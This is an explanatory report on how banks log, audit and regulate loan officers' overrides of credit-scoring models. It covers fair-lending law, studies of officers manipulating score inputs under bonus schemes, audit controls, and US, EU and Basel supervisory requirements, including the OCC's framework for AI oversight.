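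Opponents pointed to a 1976 Senate report saying that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices. They also noted that punitive damages under ECOA depend partly on how intentional the violation was, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB answered that the statute's text outweighs a committee report, and that the damages clause may simply distinguish degrees of intent. Two federal appeals courts have found that ECOA allows disparate-impact claims and two have assumed that it does, but the Supreme Court has never decided the question.

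The rule took effect on July 21. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, four organisations had sued in May to overturn it but didn't ask the court to suspend it in the meantime. The last brief is due on January 12, 2027, so the revised regulation will still apply to banks at the start of that year. ECOA protects a lender that follows an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down.

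Disparate treatment remains illegal, as Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) emphasise. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, it still includes deliberately using a neutral factor as a stand-in for a protected trait. The examiner's comparison tests for disparate treatment, so version 2 is as serious for the bank as it was before April. Version 1 no longer violates ECOA on the CFPB's reading.

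Version 1 could still be illegal under other laws. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate-impact claims. LexBlog's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) reports that New Jersey's rules expressly apply disparate-impact liability to lending, and that regulators in Massachusetts, California, New York and Illinois may also pursue such claims. A bank that lends in several states therefore has reason to keep measuring unequal effects.

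### Reasons for declining someone who passed

The April rule did not change the requirements for decline notices. A bank generally must tell a consumer applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it declines, it must give the main reasons or explain how to request them. The reasons must be specific and describe what the bank actually considered, so "did not meet our internal standards" is not enough.

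Regulation B's official commentary covers banks that combine a score with human review. If an applicant passes the score and an officer then declines him, the reasons the bank gives must come from the officer's review, even if the model used the same facts. For example, if a man passes with a score of 207 and an officer declines him because his employment was too short, the bank should give him that reason. Many systems automatically print the items that lowered the score most, such as high card balances. That notice would be false, and he might spend a year paying down his cards when his balances were not why he was declined. If a score falls in the referral band and an underwriter then declines the applicant, the reasons must come from both the score and the review.

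Intuitive overrides are hard to reconcile with these rules. An officer who declined an applicant because he "sounded rehearsed" has to name a factor she actually considered, and giving a more respectable reason instead would make the notice inaccurate. If she can't name a factor, the bank should reconsider the decline. The bank should also compare its notices with the reason codes in its log, because an examiner who finds "short employment" in one and "high debt" in the other will doubt both.

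### Finding out which group an applicant belongs to

A bank can't compare groups unless it knows who belongs to them, and Regulation B generally forbids asking applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The main exception is for home loans, where lenders must request some of this information so that the authorities can monitor them. Another law requires lenders to collect data on the owners of small businesses that apply for credit, but under the CFPB's revised rule they have until January 1, 2028 to comply.

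For credit cards and car loans, banks usually estimate race from names and addresses. A common method multiplies two figures for each racial group:

share of people with this surname who belong to the group × share of the group who live in this neighbourhood

Suppose 40 percent of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60 percent are white. Her neighbourhood is home to 3 of every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 of every 10,000 white Americans. Multiplying each group's surname percentage by its neighbourhood figure gives 1.2 and 0.6, so the estimated probability that she is Black is 1.2 ÷ 1.8, or 67 percent. The method assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group.

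Such estimates can be useful across thousands of applicants but badly wrong about an individual. Errors also distort the comparison between groups. If the method assigned a random 20 percent of each group to the other, the approval rates of 15 and 7 percent in the example would appear as 14.1 and 9.7 percent, and the gap would shrink by almost half. Real errors aren't random, because the method is most likely to miss members of group B who live in neighbourhoods where most people belong to group A. If these people are also wealthier and get more overrides, leaving them out of group B makes the gap look larger than it is.

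Several lenders' groups asked the CFPB to confirm that banks may still use these estimates of applicants' race to check their own compliance. Staff who decide applications should never see the estimates, because using them to approve or decline someone would itself be disparate treatment. A bank also can't correct a gap by telling officers to make more exceptions for group B.

### How retraining passes on biased overrides

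A model trained to copy officers' decisions will learn their bias even if nobody gives it the applicants' race. Suppose group A makes up 80 percent of a bank's low-scoring applicants in the north and 20 percent in the south, and the rest belong to group B. In both districts, officers approve 20 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B. The overall approval rate is therefore 18 percent in the north and 12 percent in the south.

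A model given only the district learns to approve northern applicants more often. If it approves people at the rates it learned for each district, 16.8 percent of group A and 13.2 percent of group B will get loans, a gap about a third as large as the officers' original one. It also penalises members of group A who live in the south. Removing the district helps only if no other variable reveals where people live. With more clues, such as the branch applicants use, the model could reproduce more of the gap.

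The officers who treated group B worse broke the law, but a model trained on their decisions applies one neutral rule to everyone. The CFPB interprets ECOA as prohibiting such a model only if the bank intends the district to stand in for race. A bank that trained the model after seeing the override comparison would find it harder to deny intent, though a court would have to decide. Setting stricter terms for the south because of who lives there would be redlining, which the OCC describes as a form of disparate treatment. The OCC also warned in 1997 that a bank using a separate scorecard for Spanish speakers risked a legal challenge, because language is so closely linked to national origin.

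Training the model on repayment avoids copying the officers' decisions, but their choice of whom to approve can still mislead it, as the 50 good overrides did. If officers approve only the safest low scorers in group B, the model will overestimate how likely the group's other low scorers are to repay. This favours group B at first, but the new loans then go bad. If officers approve almost nobody in group B, the model has too few cases to learn from.

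A field that loan officers filled in for only some applicants can also carry bias. For example, if officers asked mostly group A applicants about their savings, a blank savings field makes it more likely that the applicant belongs to group B.

### Retraining a loan model on fairness feedback

A bank might try to remove bias by asking people to mark unfair decisions and retraining the model on their answers. In *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023) tested this with members of the public and a model built on real loan applications. When a participant called a decision unfair, the researchers reversed that application's label and added it to the training data.

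The first study had 58 participants, who couldn't see how their feedback changed the model. The second had 66, who each watched fairness measures change as their own copy of the model retrained. In each study, the researchers also trained one model on all participants' feedback. The table gives the lowest group acceptance rate divided by the highest, so 1 means equal rates.

| Groups compared by | First study | Second study |
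|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.76 → 0.77 | 0.85 → 0.83 |
| Marital status | 0.65 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.75 |
| Age | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.68 → 0.63 |

The first study produced small improvements on all three. In the second, only the result for marital status improved, even though participants could see the effects of their own choices. When the researchers also used participants' changes to the importance of each variable, the age ratio fell to 0.53. Accuracy fell slightly in both studies.

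Disagreement about fairness is part of the difficulty. In the second study, 31 participants thought that people should be treated the same whether or not they belong to a legally protected group, while 25 thought that protected groups shouldn't be disproportionately disadvantaged. Their disagreement resembles the legal distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact, and a model retrained on both views has no consistent target.

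The participants had only 20 minutes, many judged the same applications, and the study did not test how trained loan officers would do. Taka and colleagues also warn that someone could deliberately make the model less fair. A reversed label records an opinion about a decision, not whether the applicant repaid, so a bank would do better to use the feedback to choose which files and variables to investigate.

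### Thin credit records and uncertainty warnings

If a bank finds biased overrides, banning all overrides would end unequal discretion, but it would also harm some applicants with thin credit records, meaning few past debts for a model to use. A recent immigrant who has paid rent on time for six years may get the same low score as someone who has never paid a regular bill. The German loan officers in the earlier study relied mainly on soft information for customers with no credit history, and under a ban the bank would have to judge those customers by the score alone.

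Another option is to override only when the model is unsure. Sargeant and colleagues analyse two ways of doing this under the UK's Equality Act 2010. The system can hide an uncertain prediction, leaving the lender to decide unaided, or it can show the prediction with a yellow warning flag. They measure uncertainty by entropy, where p is the predicted probability of default:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

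Entropy is highest, at 1, when the probability p is 50 percent. Any entropy threshold for intervening applies to everyone, so Sargeant and colleagues think using one is unlikely to be direct discrimination, the UK's counterpart to disparate treatment. But groups with thinner or noisier records may cross the threshold more often. That could be indirect discrimination, which UK law forbids unless the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

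They consider hiding the prediction harder to justify because it sends some groups into a slower and less consistent process and throws away information. A flag keeps everyone in the same process, but it can still do harm. In the case that worries them most, the model rates an applicant as a good risk, but the prediction carries a flag and a wary lender declines her. She might have got the loan without the flag. They say most lenders' overrides are no better than random or favour groups that already have an advantage, but they cite the study of bail judges for this, so the danger to borrowers is plausible but has not been measured.

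Entropy may also flag the wrong people. A model that has almost no information about an applicant may predict something near the average default rate, say 5 percent. The entropy of that prediction is only 0.29, so she gets no warning. To find thin records, a bank would do better to count the debts in the file or measure how much the prediction changes when developers retrain the model on different samples.

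Sargeant and colleagues recommend logging whether a flag appeared, whether the person agreed with the model, and why. With those records, a bank can compare groups' override rates after a flag. It can also ask every applicant with a thin credit record for the same extra evidence, such as rent payments, so that the chance of an exception doesn't depend on which officer thinks to ask.

### Legal protection for a bank's own tests

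A bank that checks its lending for discrimination may create evidence that can be used against it. Regulation B's self-test privilege keeps the results of certain voluntary tests from regulators and from people suing under ECOA, but only if the test produces new information that the bank couldn't get from its loan files. For example, a bank can send trained testers to branches to pose as customers. The override comparison in this section normally isn't protected, because it analyses existing applications. Advice from the bank's lawyers may be confidential, but the override log is not.

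This gives a cautious bank a reason not to run the comparison, but a weaker one than it seems, because an examiner can request the same override log and do the calculation. A bank that runs the comparison first can correct its officers' practice before it harms more applicants.

The bank can also run a test that is more likely to qualify for the privilege. Suppose it invents 200 loan files and makes two versions of each, identical except for a name that suggests group A or group B. Different underwriters decide the two versions, unaware of the test. If the decisions differ in 30 pairs and the group A version is the one approved in 24 of them, chance alone would produce a result at least that favourable to group A about one time in 1,400. The regulation also lets a bank ask real applicants about their race for a qualifying self-test, as long as it tells them they don't have to answer.

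The privilege covers the results of a test but not the fact that the bank ran it, and the bank loses the privilege if it uses the results in its own defence. The privilege may not help against a claim under state law. If the results suggest that a violation probably occurred, the bank keeps the privilege only if it takes appropriate corrective action, which may mean finding the applicants it wrongly declined and offering them credit.

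## How overrides get hidden and what is lost

Loan officers have reasons to avoid recording an override, much as a bank may avoid testing its lending for discrimination because someone could use the results against it. Officers have to justify an override in writing, a manager may question it, and their names stay on the loan if the borrower defaults. An officer who disagrees with the model can sometimes get the loan approved in a way that doesn't count as an override, or she can just accept the model's result. Either way, the override rate falls even though the model hasn't improved.

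### Five ways an override disappears

| What staff do | Why they do it | Trace in the data | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the inputs until the score passes | The loan counts toward a bonus | Several scores for one application, the last just past the cutoff | Keep every score and compare the inputs with documents |
| Choose a safe reason code | Nobody questions that code | One officer uses it far more than colleagues do, with thin evidence | Look for the evidence in a random sample of files |
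| Steer applicants before scoring | A likely decline takes time and earns nothing | Few low scorers; many enquiries that never become applications | Log enquiries and send testers to branches |
| Call the override a referral | Referrals don't count toward the override limit | Referrals at scores outside the referral band | Recalculate overrides from the score, cutoff and final decision |
| Accept the model's answer | Agreeing takes a click and disagreeing takes a form | Very short reviews and almost no disagreement | Plant errors in test files and review a sample of agreements |

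Relabelled overrides are the easiest to find. Suppose a bank refers applicants who score from 190 to 210 to an underwriter, and an officer sends one with 186 as a "referral for missing documents". If the underwriter approves the application, the log shows an approved referral. An analyst who ignores the label and compares the decision with the stored score will count it as a low-side override.

Steering is much harder to detect because the customer never gets a score. An officer who expects a decline may tell her not to bother applying. If a quarter of applicants at similar branches score below the cutoff, a branch with 200 applicants should have about 50 low scorers. If it has 10, either its customers are unusually creditworthy or staff are turning people away. People who are turned away get no decision or reasons, and the bank can't find out whether the officer or the model would have been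 right about them.

Bank staff handle some cases outside the system for good reasons. For *Crediting Humans* (2025), Züger, Mahlow and colleagues interviewed 19 experts on German consumer lending, ten of whom worked for lenders. One banker recalled a home loan for parents on parental leave that a colleague handled entirely by hand. Staff also described applicants whose circumstances didn't fit the data fields. The banks allowed and valued such exceptions. But if a bank doesn't log the cases it handles by hand, its developers may never learn that the model misjudges parents on leave.

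### Changing the inputs when overrides are impossible

A bank could try to solve these problems by forbidding overrides. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studies a large European bank that did so for consumer loans. The bank rated applicants from 1 (safest) to 24 (riskiest) using only hard information, such as income, debts, account history and a credit bureau score, and automatically rejected anyone rated worse than a cutoff. Loan officers couldn't overrule a rejection, but they could change the inputs and ask for another rating.

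The officers had a strong reason to do that. Their bonus, worth up to 25 percent of their fixed salary, depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether borrowers repaid. The bank also ranked them against each other at least once a week. It checked documents for only a random sample of loans, and only after approving them.

The bank's official systems kept only the last rating for each application. One risk-management system archived every rating attempt, though officers generally didn't know this and the bank had rarely used the archive. The archive showed that officers had requested 442,255 ratings for 242,011 applications between May 2008 and June 2010.

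In May 2009, a customer with €23,000 of debt applied for a €4,000 loan and got a rating of 12, which missed the cutoff of 11. The loan officer raised the customer's monthly income from €1,900 to €1,950, but the rating stayed at 12. Half a minute later, the officer cut the debts to €10,000, and the rating improved to 11. The officer then manually rejected the application and entered debts of €19,000, which brought the rating back to 12. Less than a minute later, the officer changed the debts back to €10,000 and made the loan.

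To find out whether this was common, Berg and colleagues studied a change in the cutoff. On January 1, 2009, the bank tightened it from 14 to 11 because of the financial crisis but left officers' lending targets the same. An applicant with a first rating of 12 would have passed in December but failed in January. The average number of attempts for such applicants rose from 1.93 to 2.76, while it hardly changed for applicants with the best ratings, who passed under both cutoffs. About 16 percent of all applications that failed on the first attempt passed on the last.

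If officers were only correcting typing errors, borrowers with the same final rating should have defaulted equally often, however many attempts the rating took. The table gives 12-month default rates for loans that only just passed.

| Final rating | One or two attempts | More than two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 14, before the change | 7.1% | 12.2% |
| 11, after the change | 7.8% | 10.1% |

The number of attempts made no significant difference to default rates for loans with better ratings, where officers had no need to cheat. Defaults were also higher when the attempts followed each other quickly and when officers had reduced the customer's recorded debts or living costs. An officer needs a document to support a higher income, but can lower the recorded debts by leaving a debt out. The first rating predicted default, and the change between the first and last ratings added no useful information.

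The number of attempts is only an indirect sign of manipulation, since some customers who needed several may have had complicated finances. But that wouldn't explain why the extra attempts moved with the cutoff. The published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), reports that manipulation was widespread, that officers with poor sales manipulated more toward the end of the year, and that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

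False inputs also damage the next model. Suppose borrowers who owe €10,000 default at a rate of 4 percent and those who owe €23,000 at 10 percent. If a fifth of the borrowers recorded as owing €10,000 really owe €23,000, that group will default at a rate of 5.2 percent. A model trained on these records will overstate the risk of honest applicants with small debts and understate how much larger debts raise the risk of default.

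The bank also loses the officers' reasons. Some officers may have entered lower debts for a customer because they knew something good about the customer that the rating left out. If they had recorded an override with a reason code instead, the bank could have tested whether they were right. In the archive, the bank can't distinguish them from officers who only wanted the bonus.

### Flattering answers instead of overrides

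Requiring a second person to approve ratings may lead loan officers to influence them in less visible ways than overriding the model. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, examined 10,568 ratings of small businesses at six Swiss banks that used the same model. The model combined a company's financial data with the loan officer's answers to seven questions about matters such as the quality of its management. The officer could then override the result, but had to file a report explaining why. For 77 percent of the ratings, a credit officer whose pay did not depend on loan volume had to approve the final rating.

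Loan officers proposed higher ratings when a second person had to approve them. About one in five proposed ratings was a notch higher than it would have been without that requirement. For financially strong companies, whose ratings depended most on loan officers' answers to seven questions, officers mainly inflated their answers instead of filing overrides. This made sense because credit officers reversed about one in six overrides but rarely corrected inflated answers. Experienced loan officers were especially likely to inflate their answers.

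The written reports were also a weak source of information. The banks accepted general explanations such as "bank-specific reasons", which an officer can give with little risk. A bank can look for inflated answers by comparing an officer's answers about companies whose ratings need approval with the same officer's answers about similar companies whose ratings don't.

The approval requirement applied more often to larger companies, and much more often at some banks than at others, so differences between the banks could explain part of the result. At the one bank with many ratings both with and without the requirement, the estimated inflation was smaller and became statistically uncertain once the researchers allowed for officers' experience.

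### Bad news that officers ignore

The European and Swiss officers were trying to get approvals the model might have prevented. A bonus for lending can also discourage high-side overrides, which an officer can avoid without falsifying anything. If he hears that a high-scoring business is about to lose its main customer, he can approve the loan and say nothing, and the log will show that he agreed with the model.

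An experiment at a large US bank suggests that this happens. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014), a later version of their study of officers' incentives, covers more than 30,000 small-business applications in New England. In January 2005, the bank moved about half of its loan officers from a fixed salary to 80 percent of that salary plus a bonus, and kept the others on fixed pay. Half of the bonus was based on the dollars they lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on how quickly they decided.

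Management wanted officers to find new customers, but they didn't attract significantly more applications, or better ones. They did make 31 percent more loans, and the average loan was 15 percent larger. They approved more than the business had asked for in 17 percent of cases, compared with about 3.5 percent among officers on fixed pay.

The approved borrowers looked as safe on paper as before, but 5.2 percent of the loans made under the bonus scheme fell at least 90 days behind within a year, compared with 4.2 percent of the others. That rate is 24 percent higher, and the researchers put the increase at 28 percent after adjusting for differences between officers, industries and months. Officers on the bonus also gave external credit scores nearly twice as much weight in their decisions, and their own risk ratings of the applicants no longer had a detectable effect.

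Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that the officers had stopped acting on unfavourable soft information. They couldn't observe that information directly, so they inferred this from the extra defaults among borrowers who looked equally good. The larger loans also explain part of the extra defaults, since a business that could repay $400,000 may fail to repay $460,000. Loans for more than the borrower had requested did default more often.

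The researchers also fitted a default model to the bank's 2004 loans and used it to predict defaults in 2005. The predictions worked for loans made by officers on fixed pay but had no relation to actual defaults on loans made by officers on the bonus. The model failed mainly on unusually large loans, and for loans of ordinary size it worked about as well in both groups. A developer who knew only that the predictions had failed might have retrained the model on the new loans, fitting it to how borrowers performed under a bonus scheme that the bank was about to abandon.

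The bank gave the bonus to officers whose personnel records were held on one of its two computer systems. The assignment wasn't random, but the two groups' applications and loans had shown no significant differences the year before. In early 2006, the bank's risk managers, who had monitored the pilot every month, reported that defaults were higher than expected, and the bank returned everyone to a fixed salary. An earlier version of the paper, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), estimated that about 10 percent of the loans made under the scheme were likely to lose money.

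### What a very low override rate can mean

It would have been a serious mistake to take the European bank's override rate of zero as evidence of a good model. The FDIC treats a lack of exceptions as a possible warning sign. It also says that policy exceptions should be rare when a system approves loans automatically, and that overrides are more likely when people use judgement. A low override rate is therefore more surprising at a bank whose underwriters read every file than at one that approves loans automatically.

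A low override rate may mean that staff are hiding overrides, but it may also mean that the model is good, that staff lack the authority to disagree with it, or that they accept its answers without thinking. Suppose three offices each override 1 percent of the model's decisions. To find out why, the bank secretly adds 20 test files to each office's work, each containing a serious error, such as another person's credit bureau file. Staff decide the cases as usual and then tell an auditor in confidence what they noticed.

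| | Errors noticed | Errors acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Office A | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Office B | 16 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Office C | 4 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Office A's staff read the files and correct the model when they need to, so its low override rate could well mean that the model is good. The bank should still compare predicted and actual defaults, because staff who can spot the wrong bureau file may not notice a badly weighted variable. Staff in Office B see problems but don't feel able to act on them, while staff in Office C hardly look for them. More training might help Office C but would do little for Office B.

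The interviews by Züger and colleagues suggest what produces an office like B. They found that staff may be less willing to depart from a recommendation if they fear serious consequences for a single wrong decision. It also matters whether the bank promotes staff for accurate forecasts or for the amount they lend, and whether it welcomes criticism of its system. The risk analysts who reviewed uncertain cases had wide freedom to decide.

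What staff believe about the model can lead them to accept its output automatically. The banks used fairly simple rules managers had set, but some people who worked with these systems every day called them AI and overestimated what they could do. Someone who thinks the system has already considered everything has little reason to read the file. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has warned that operators may end up "going on autopilot", according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. The German interviews identify plausible causes, but with only 19 people interviewed, they can't show how common each one is.

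### The case for limiting overrides

Discretion helped the suppliers with the slider, but many overrides are mistakes, as the Spanish loans and the bail decisions showed. Encouraging as many overrides as possible is therefore a poor way for a bank to deal with hidden disagreement. Mistakes also depend on when people decide. *Making Sense of Soft Information*, a study of a large US credit union, found that using soft information led to worse loans when officers were busy, before weekends and around national holidays. Workload and timing aren't sales incentives, so better pay schemes wouldn't prevent these errors.

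Frequent overrides also make losses harder to forecast. Suppose a bank approves 10,000 applicants above its cutoff and expects 3 percent, or 300, to default. If officers also approve 1,000 low scorers, who default at 12 percent, the bank makes 10 percent more loans but has 120 more defaults, 40 percent more than it planned for. The FDIC says such a bank has "broken its odds", and expects managers to use overrides with considerable caution if the scoring system predicts losses well.

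A limit on overrides can protect applicants too. Someone who gets a loan she can't repay may face collection calls and a damaged credit record. Fewer exceptions also give officers less room to favour one group over another. And an officer under pressure from a persistent customer, or from his own manager, can cite the limit as a reason to refuse.

Officers may respond to the limit by hiding overrides, as they did at the European bank, an extreme case where the limit was zero. A bank can reduce this risk by limiting the number of loans approved through overrides while letting officers record a disagreement with any decision. For instance, each branch could approve up to five applicants below the cutoff each month. The bank would decline the other low scorers, keep the officers' reasons for disagreeing, and later check how those applicants repaid other lenders. The limit should apply only to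 low-side overrides, because a limit on declines could force an officer to approve an applicant even after discovering that she lied about her job.

### Controls that don't discourage honest overrides

The simplest protection against altered inputs is to save every scoring attempt and require a reason for each change. An auditor can then check the documents only for applications that crossed the cutoff on a later attempt, which is much less work than checking every loan. The European bank already saved every attempt, but its officers entered the first version honestly at least partly because they didn't know this. Once officers know, they may work out which numbers will pass before they enter anything. The bank should therefore also look for an unusually large number of first scores just above the cutoff. Berg and colleagues found no such excess.

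A second reviewer can catch mistakes as well as manipulation, though the evidence is mixed. *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015) analysed 75,000 mortgage applications at a bank where risk managers had to approve loans that looked risky on hard information. Their involvement cut default rates by more than half. At the Swiss banks, by contrast, a second approval did not make the ratings more informative. Brown and colleagues point out that small-business officers have more discretion than mortgage officers and may hold more soft information. A reviewer can check a salary certificate much more easily than a loan officer's opinion of a company's management.

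The review is a better test if the reviewer decides without seeing the officer's decision. For small businesses, the bank could also hide the officer's answers about management and have the reviewer phone the owner and answer the questions independently. That would be too expensive for every loan, but a random sample would show which officers regularly give more flattering answers than their reviewers do.

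Having staff decide some files before they see the score can help too. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini, 2015) describes a randomised trial at a bank that lends to small businesses, where credit committee members worked harder and got more done when they expected a score to become available. Comparing staff's first and final decisions also shows whether they disagreed with the model and, if so, whether they were willing to act on that disagreement.

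The bank should also review decisions in which staff agreed with the model. If auditors read only overrides, staff can avoid questions by agreeing. If 5 percent of agreements contain a missed problem, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, recommends logging what reviewers considered when they challenged a decision and having a way to re-review or overturn decisions if one reviewer goes wrong. It also suggests mystery shopping with deliberately misleading information, which is similar to the planted errors in the three offices.

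When auditors read an override, they should judge it by what the officer knew that day. They can ask whether the fact behind the override was true, whether the model already included it, and whether the officer would have accepted it from another applicant. Even an officer who makes 50 excellent overrides, each with a 6 percent chance of default, has about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one borrower default. If the bank punishes officers for each default, almost everyone who overrides regularly will eventually be punished, and the rest will learn to agree with the model. Auditors should use repayment to judge an officer's overrides as a group.

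Officers can game a target for the number of overrides by relabelling overrides to lower the count or overriding trivial cases to raise it. An unusual override rate should not affect anyone's bonus until someone has read the files.

Changing how the bank pays its officers deals with the motive for hiding overrides. *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2013) tested several pay schemes on loan officers from a commercial bank, who made 14,675 decisions on actual loan applications, according to an earlier version (Cole, 2011). Some officers were paid for each loan they approved, some only if the loan performed, and some earned more for loans that performed but paid a penalty for defaults. Strong rewards and penalties led to more careful screening and more profitable lending. The effect was weaker when officers had to wait for the money or when the bank limited their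 losses, and real pay schemes usually include both the delay and the limit.

An officer who loses money on every default but nothing for wrongly declining an applicant has a reason to decline anyone who looks risky. The bank won't see the resulting mistakes in its repayment data, but it can offset this incentive by including blind reviews of declines in the officer's evaluation.

Officers may also produce better information when their judgement counts. In 2002 and 2003, many Chinese banks gave individual loan officers more authority over loans. Qian, Strahan and Yang (2015), in *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use*, found that internal risk ratings at the bank they studied predicted loan outcomes better after this change. A bank can give its officers a similar reason to take the override log seriously by telling them what happened to the borrowers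 they approved and whether developers tested the facts the officers reported.

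## What supervisors and AI law now require

The law requires some banks to log overrides, while others do so because the record is useful. As of late 2026, the strictest duties apply to banks in the EU and UK that use their own ratings of borrowers to calculate how much capital they need. US federal guidance on models no longer mentions overrides. The EU's AI Act will add duties for lenders that score individuals from December 2, 2027.

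Supervisors can penalise a bank for breaking a binding rule. Guidance only describes what they consider good practice, and a bank may depart from it if it manages the risk in another way.

### The US guidance of April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the three federal banking agencies issued revised guidance on model risk management (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve, Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC). It replaced the 2011 guidance and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and its examiners' booklet on model risk.

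The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that depend on many complex models or do business outside ordinary community banking.

Even the largest banks don't have to follow the guidance. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies write that it sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. But a footnote says they may still act against a violation of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

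The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates. It excludes fixed rules that are not based on such theory. A credit score normally counts as a model, but a rule to decline anyone with a recent bankruptcy does not. When that rule overrides a good score, the guidance covers the score but not the rule, even though the rule may be wrong.

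### What a bank can infer from the missing word

The new guidance does not use the word "override", but it covers three closely related subjects. The agencies say that feedback from a model's users provides business insights that improve later development, and that managers may question a model's assumptions when its results are unexpected. They also describe outcomes analysis, which compares a model's predictions with what happened, and mention overlays.

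A bank could fit an override log under the first two, since an officer's reason code is user feedback and the repayment of override loans is an outcome. But the guidance doesn't tell the bank to examine override loans separately, and if it doesn't, the total for all loans can hide the evidence. Suppose the bank with 190 small-business overrides has 6,000 small-business loans, and the model predicts 200 defaults among them. The override loans have 11 defaults instead of the predicted 23, and the rest perform exactly as predicted, so the total is 188. Chance alone would produce a total that low about one time in five, so an analyst who checks only the total will see nothing wrong with the model.

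Under the 2011 guidance, a model often needed revision if overrides were frequent or consistently improved its performance. The agencies now suggest that a bank consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping a model when results deviate persistently from thresholds the bank has set. A bank that wants overrides to trigger a review therefore has to set a threshold for them in its own policy.

A bank can reasonably read the guidance as setting no maximum override rate, prescribing no formula and requiring no log. But examiners can still treat approving large numbers of low-scoring applicants at a loss as an unsafe practice. The OCC's credit card handbook, which includes a sample table for tracking overrides, is not on the agency's list of withdrawn documents. Discrimination law still gives a bank reason to record why it treated two similar applicants differently.

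The agencies did not explain why they left overrides out, and the text is consistent with either of two reasons. They may have thought overrides too detailed for a shorter document based on general principles, or they may have wanted to stop examiners from treating a high override rate as a fault in itself.

### Generative AI and the OCC's November framework

The April guidance covers traditional statistical models and AI, except generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions on its own. It therefore covers a machine-learning credit score but not a language model that drafts credit memos. The agencies still expect banks to determine suitable controls for such tools through their own governance.

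In April, the agencies planned to publish a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI. The request would let banks and others comment before any further guidance. By early December, the agencies did not appear to have published it.

*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that regulators had begun raising AI during routine examinations. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, and their umbrella group has now given them a set of questions, document requests and risk tiers for inspecting AI, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

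The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners issued on November 4, is the federal document closest to filling the gap. "Super intelligence" is a new official name for what US law calls artificial intelligence, plus its expected future abilities, so the framework applies to systems that banks already use. It covers credit decisions but is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems.

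In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the potential harm from a failure increases, however sophisticated the system is. A simple rule-based agent that can send payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, a system that declines applicants automatically would be riskier than one that writes a memo for an underwriter to check.

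*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes two forms of human control in the OCC's framework. A person "in the loop" approves each output before the bank uses it, while a person "on the loop" watches the system and can step in. For a credit memo, an officer in the loop leaves an edited draft, but an officer on the loop may leave no record unless something goes wrong. The framework also suggests that banks consider how they govern data created through use of the system, including logs and feedback. Morrison Foerster notes that the framework creates no new requirements or expectations for banks.

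### The Basel rule on ratings and capital

Capital is the part of a bank's funding, mostly from shareholders, that absorbs losses. Riskier loans require more of it. Most banks calculate how much they need using standard percentages that regulators set, but some have permission to use their own estimates of each borrower's probability of default. This is called the internal ratings-based approach. Its standards are set by the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from around the world.

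Under the Basel formula for an ordinary company loan, an override that lowers the borrower's estimated probability of default from 2 to 1 percent reduces the required capital by about a fifth. A bank therefore gains from upgrades even if it would have made the same loans on the same terms without them, which is a good reason for supervisors to monitor upgrades.

The Basel standard also requires a bank whose ratings come from a model to name the staff responsible for approving overrides, identify the overrides, and track their performance separately. If ratings rest on expert judgement, the bank must state when officers may override a rating, by how much, and who may do so.

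The committee set no maximum override rate and did not say what a bank should do when overrides outperform the model. Its standards bind banks only once a country writes them into its own law. Most US banks use the standard percentages, so the override rule doesn't apply to them.

### The EU's binding version

The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation applies directly to banks, without national legislation. It requires a bank with approved internal ratings to document when human judgement may override the inputs or outputs of the rating process, and who approves overrides. The bank must also record each override and the person responsible, then analyse how the affected loans performed.

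EU law goes further than Basel by requiring this analysis for each responsible person. That would help a bank find someone like the lenient underwriter, but one person's overrides are often too few to judge them by. Suppose a credit officer upgrades 12 companies a year, each with a true default risk of 2 percent. She will see no defaults in about four years out of five. If the true risk is 4 percent, she will still see none in about three years out of five. The bank can therefore comply with the law every year but learn almost nothing about her judgement until it pools several years of her overrides.

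The regulation also requires staff to consider relevant information that the model doesn't use, and requires the bank to document how it combines human judgement with the model's result. Someone who doesn't benefit directly from the lending decision must make or approve each company's rating. The Swiss banks' experience with inflated answers suggests that this second approval won't catch everything.

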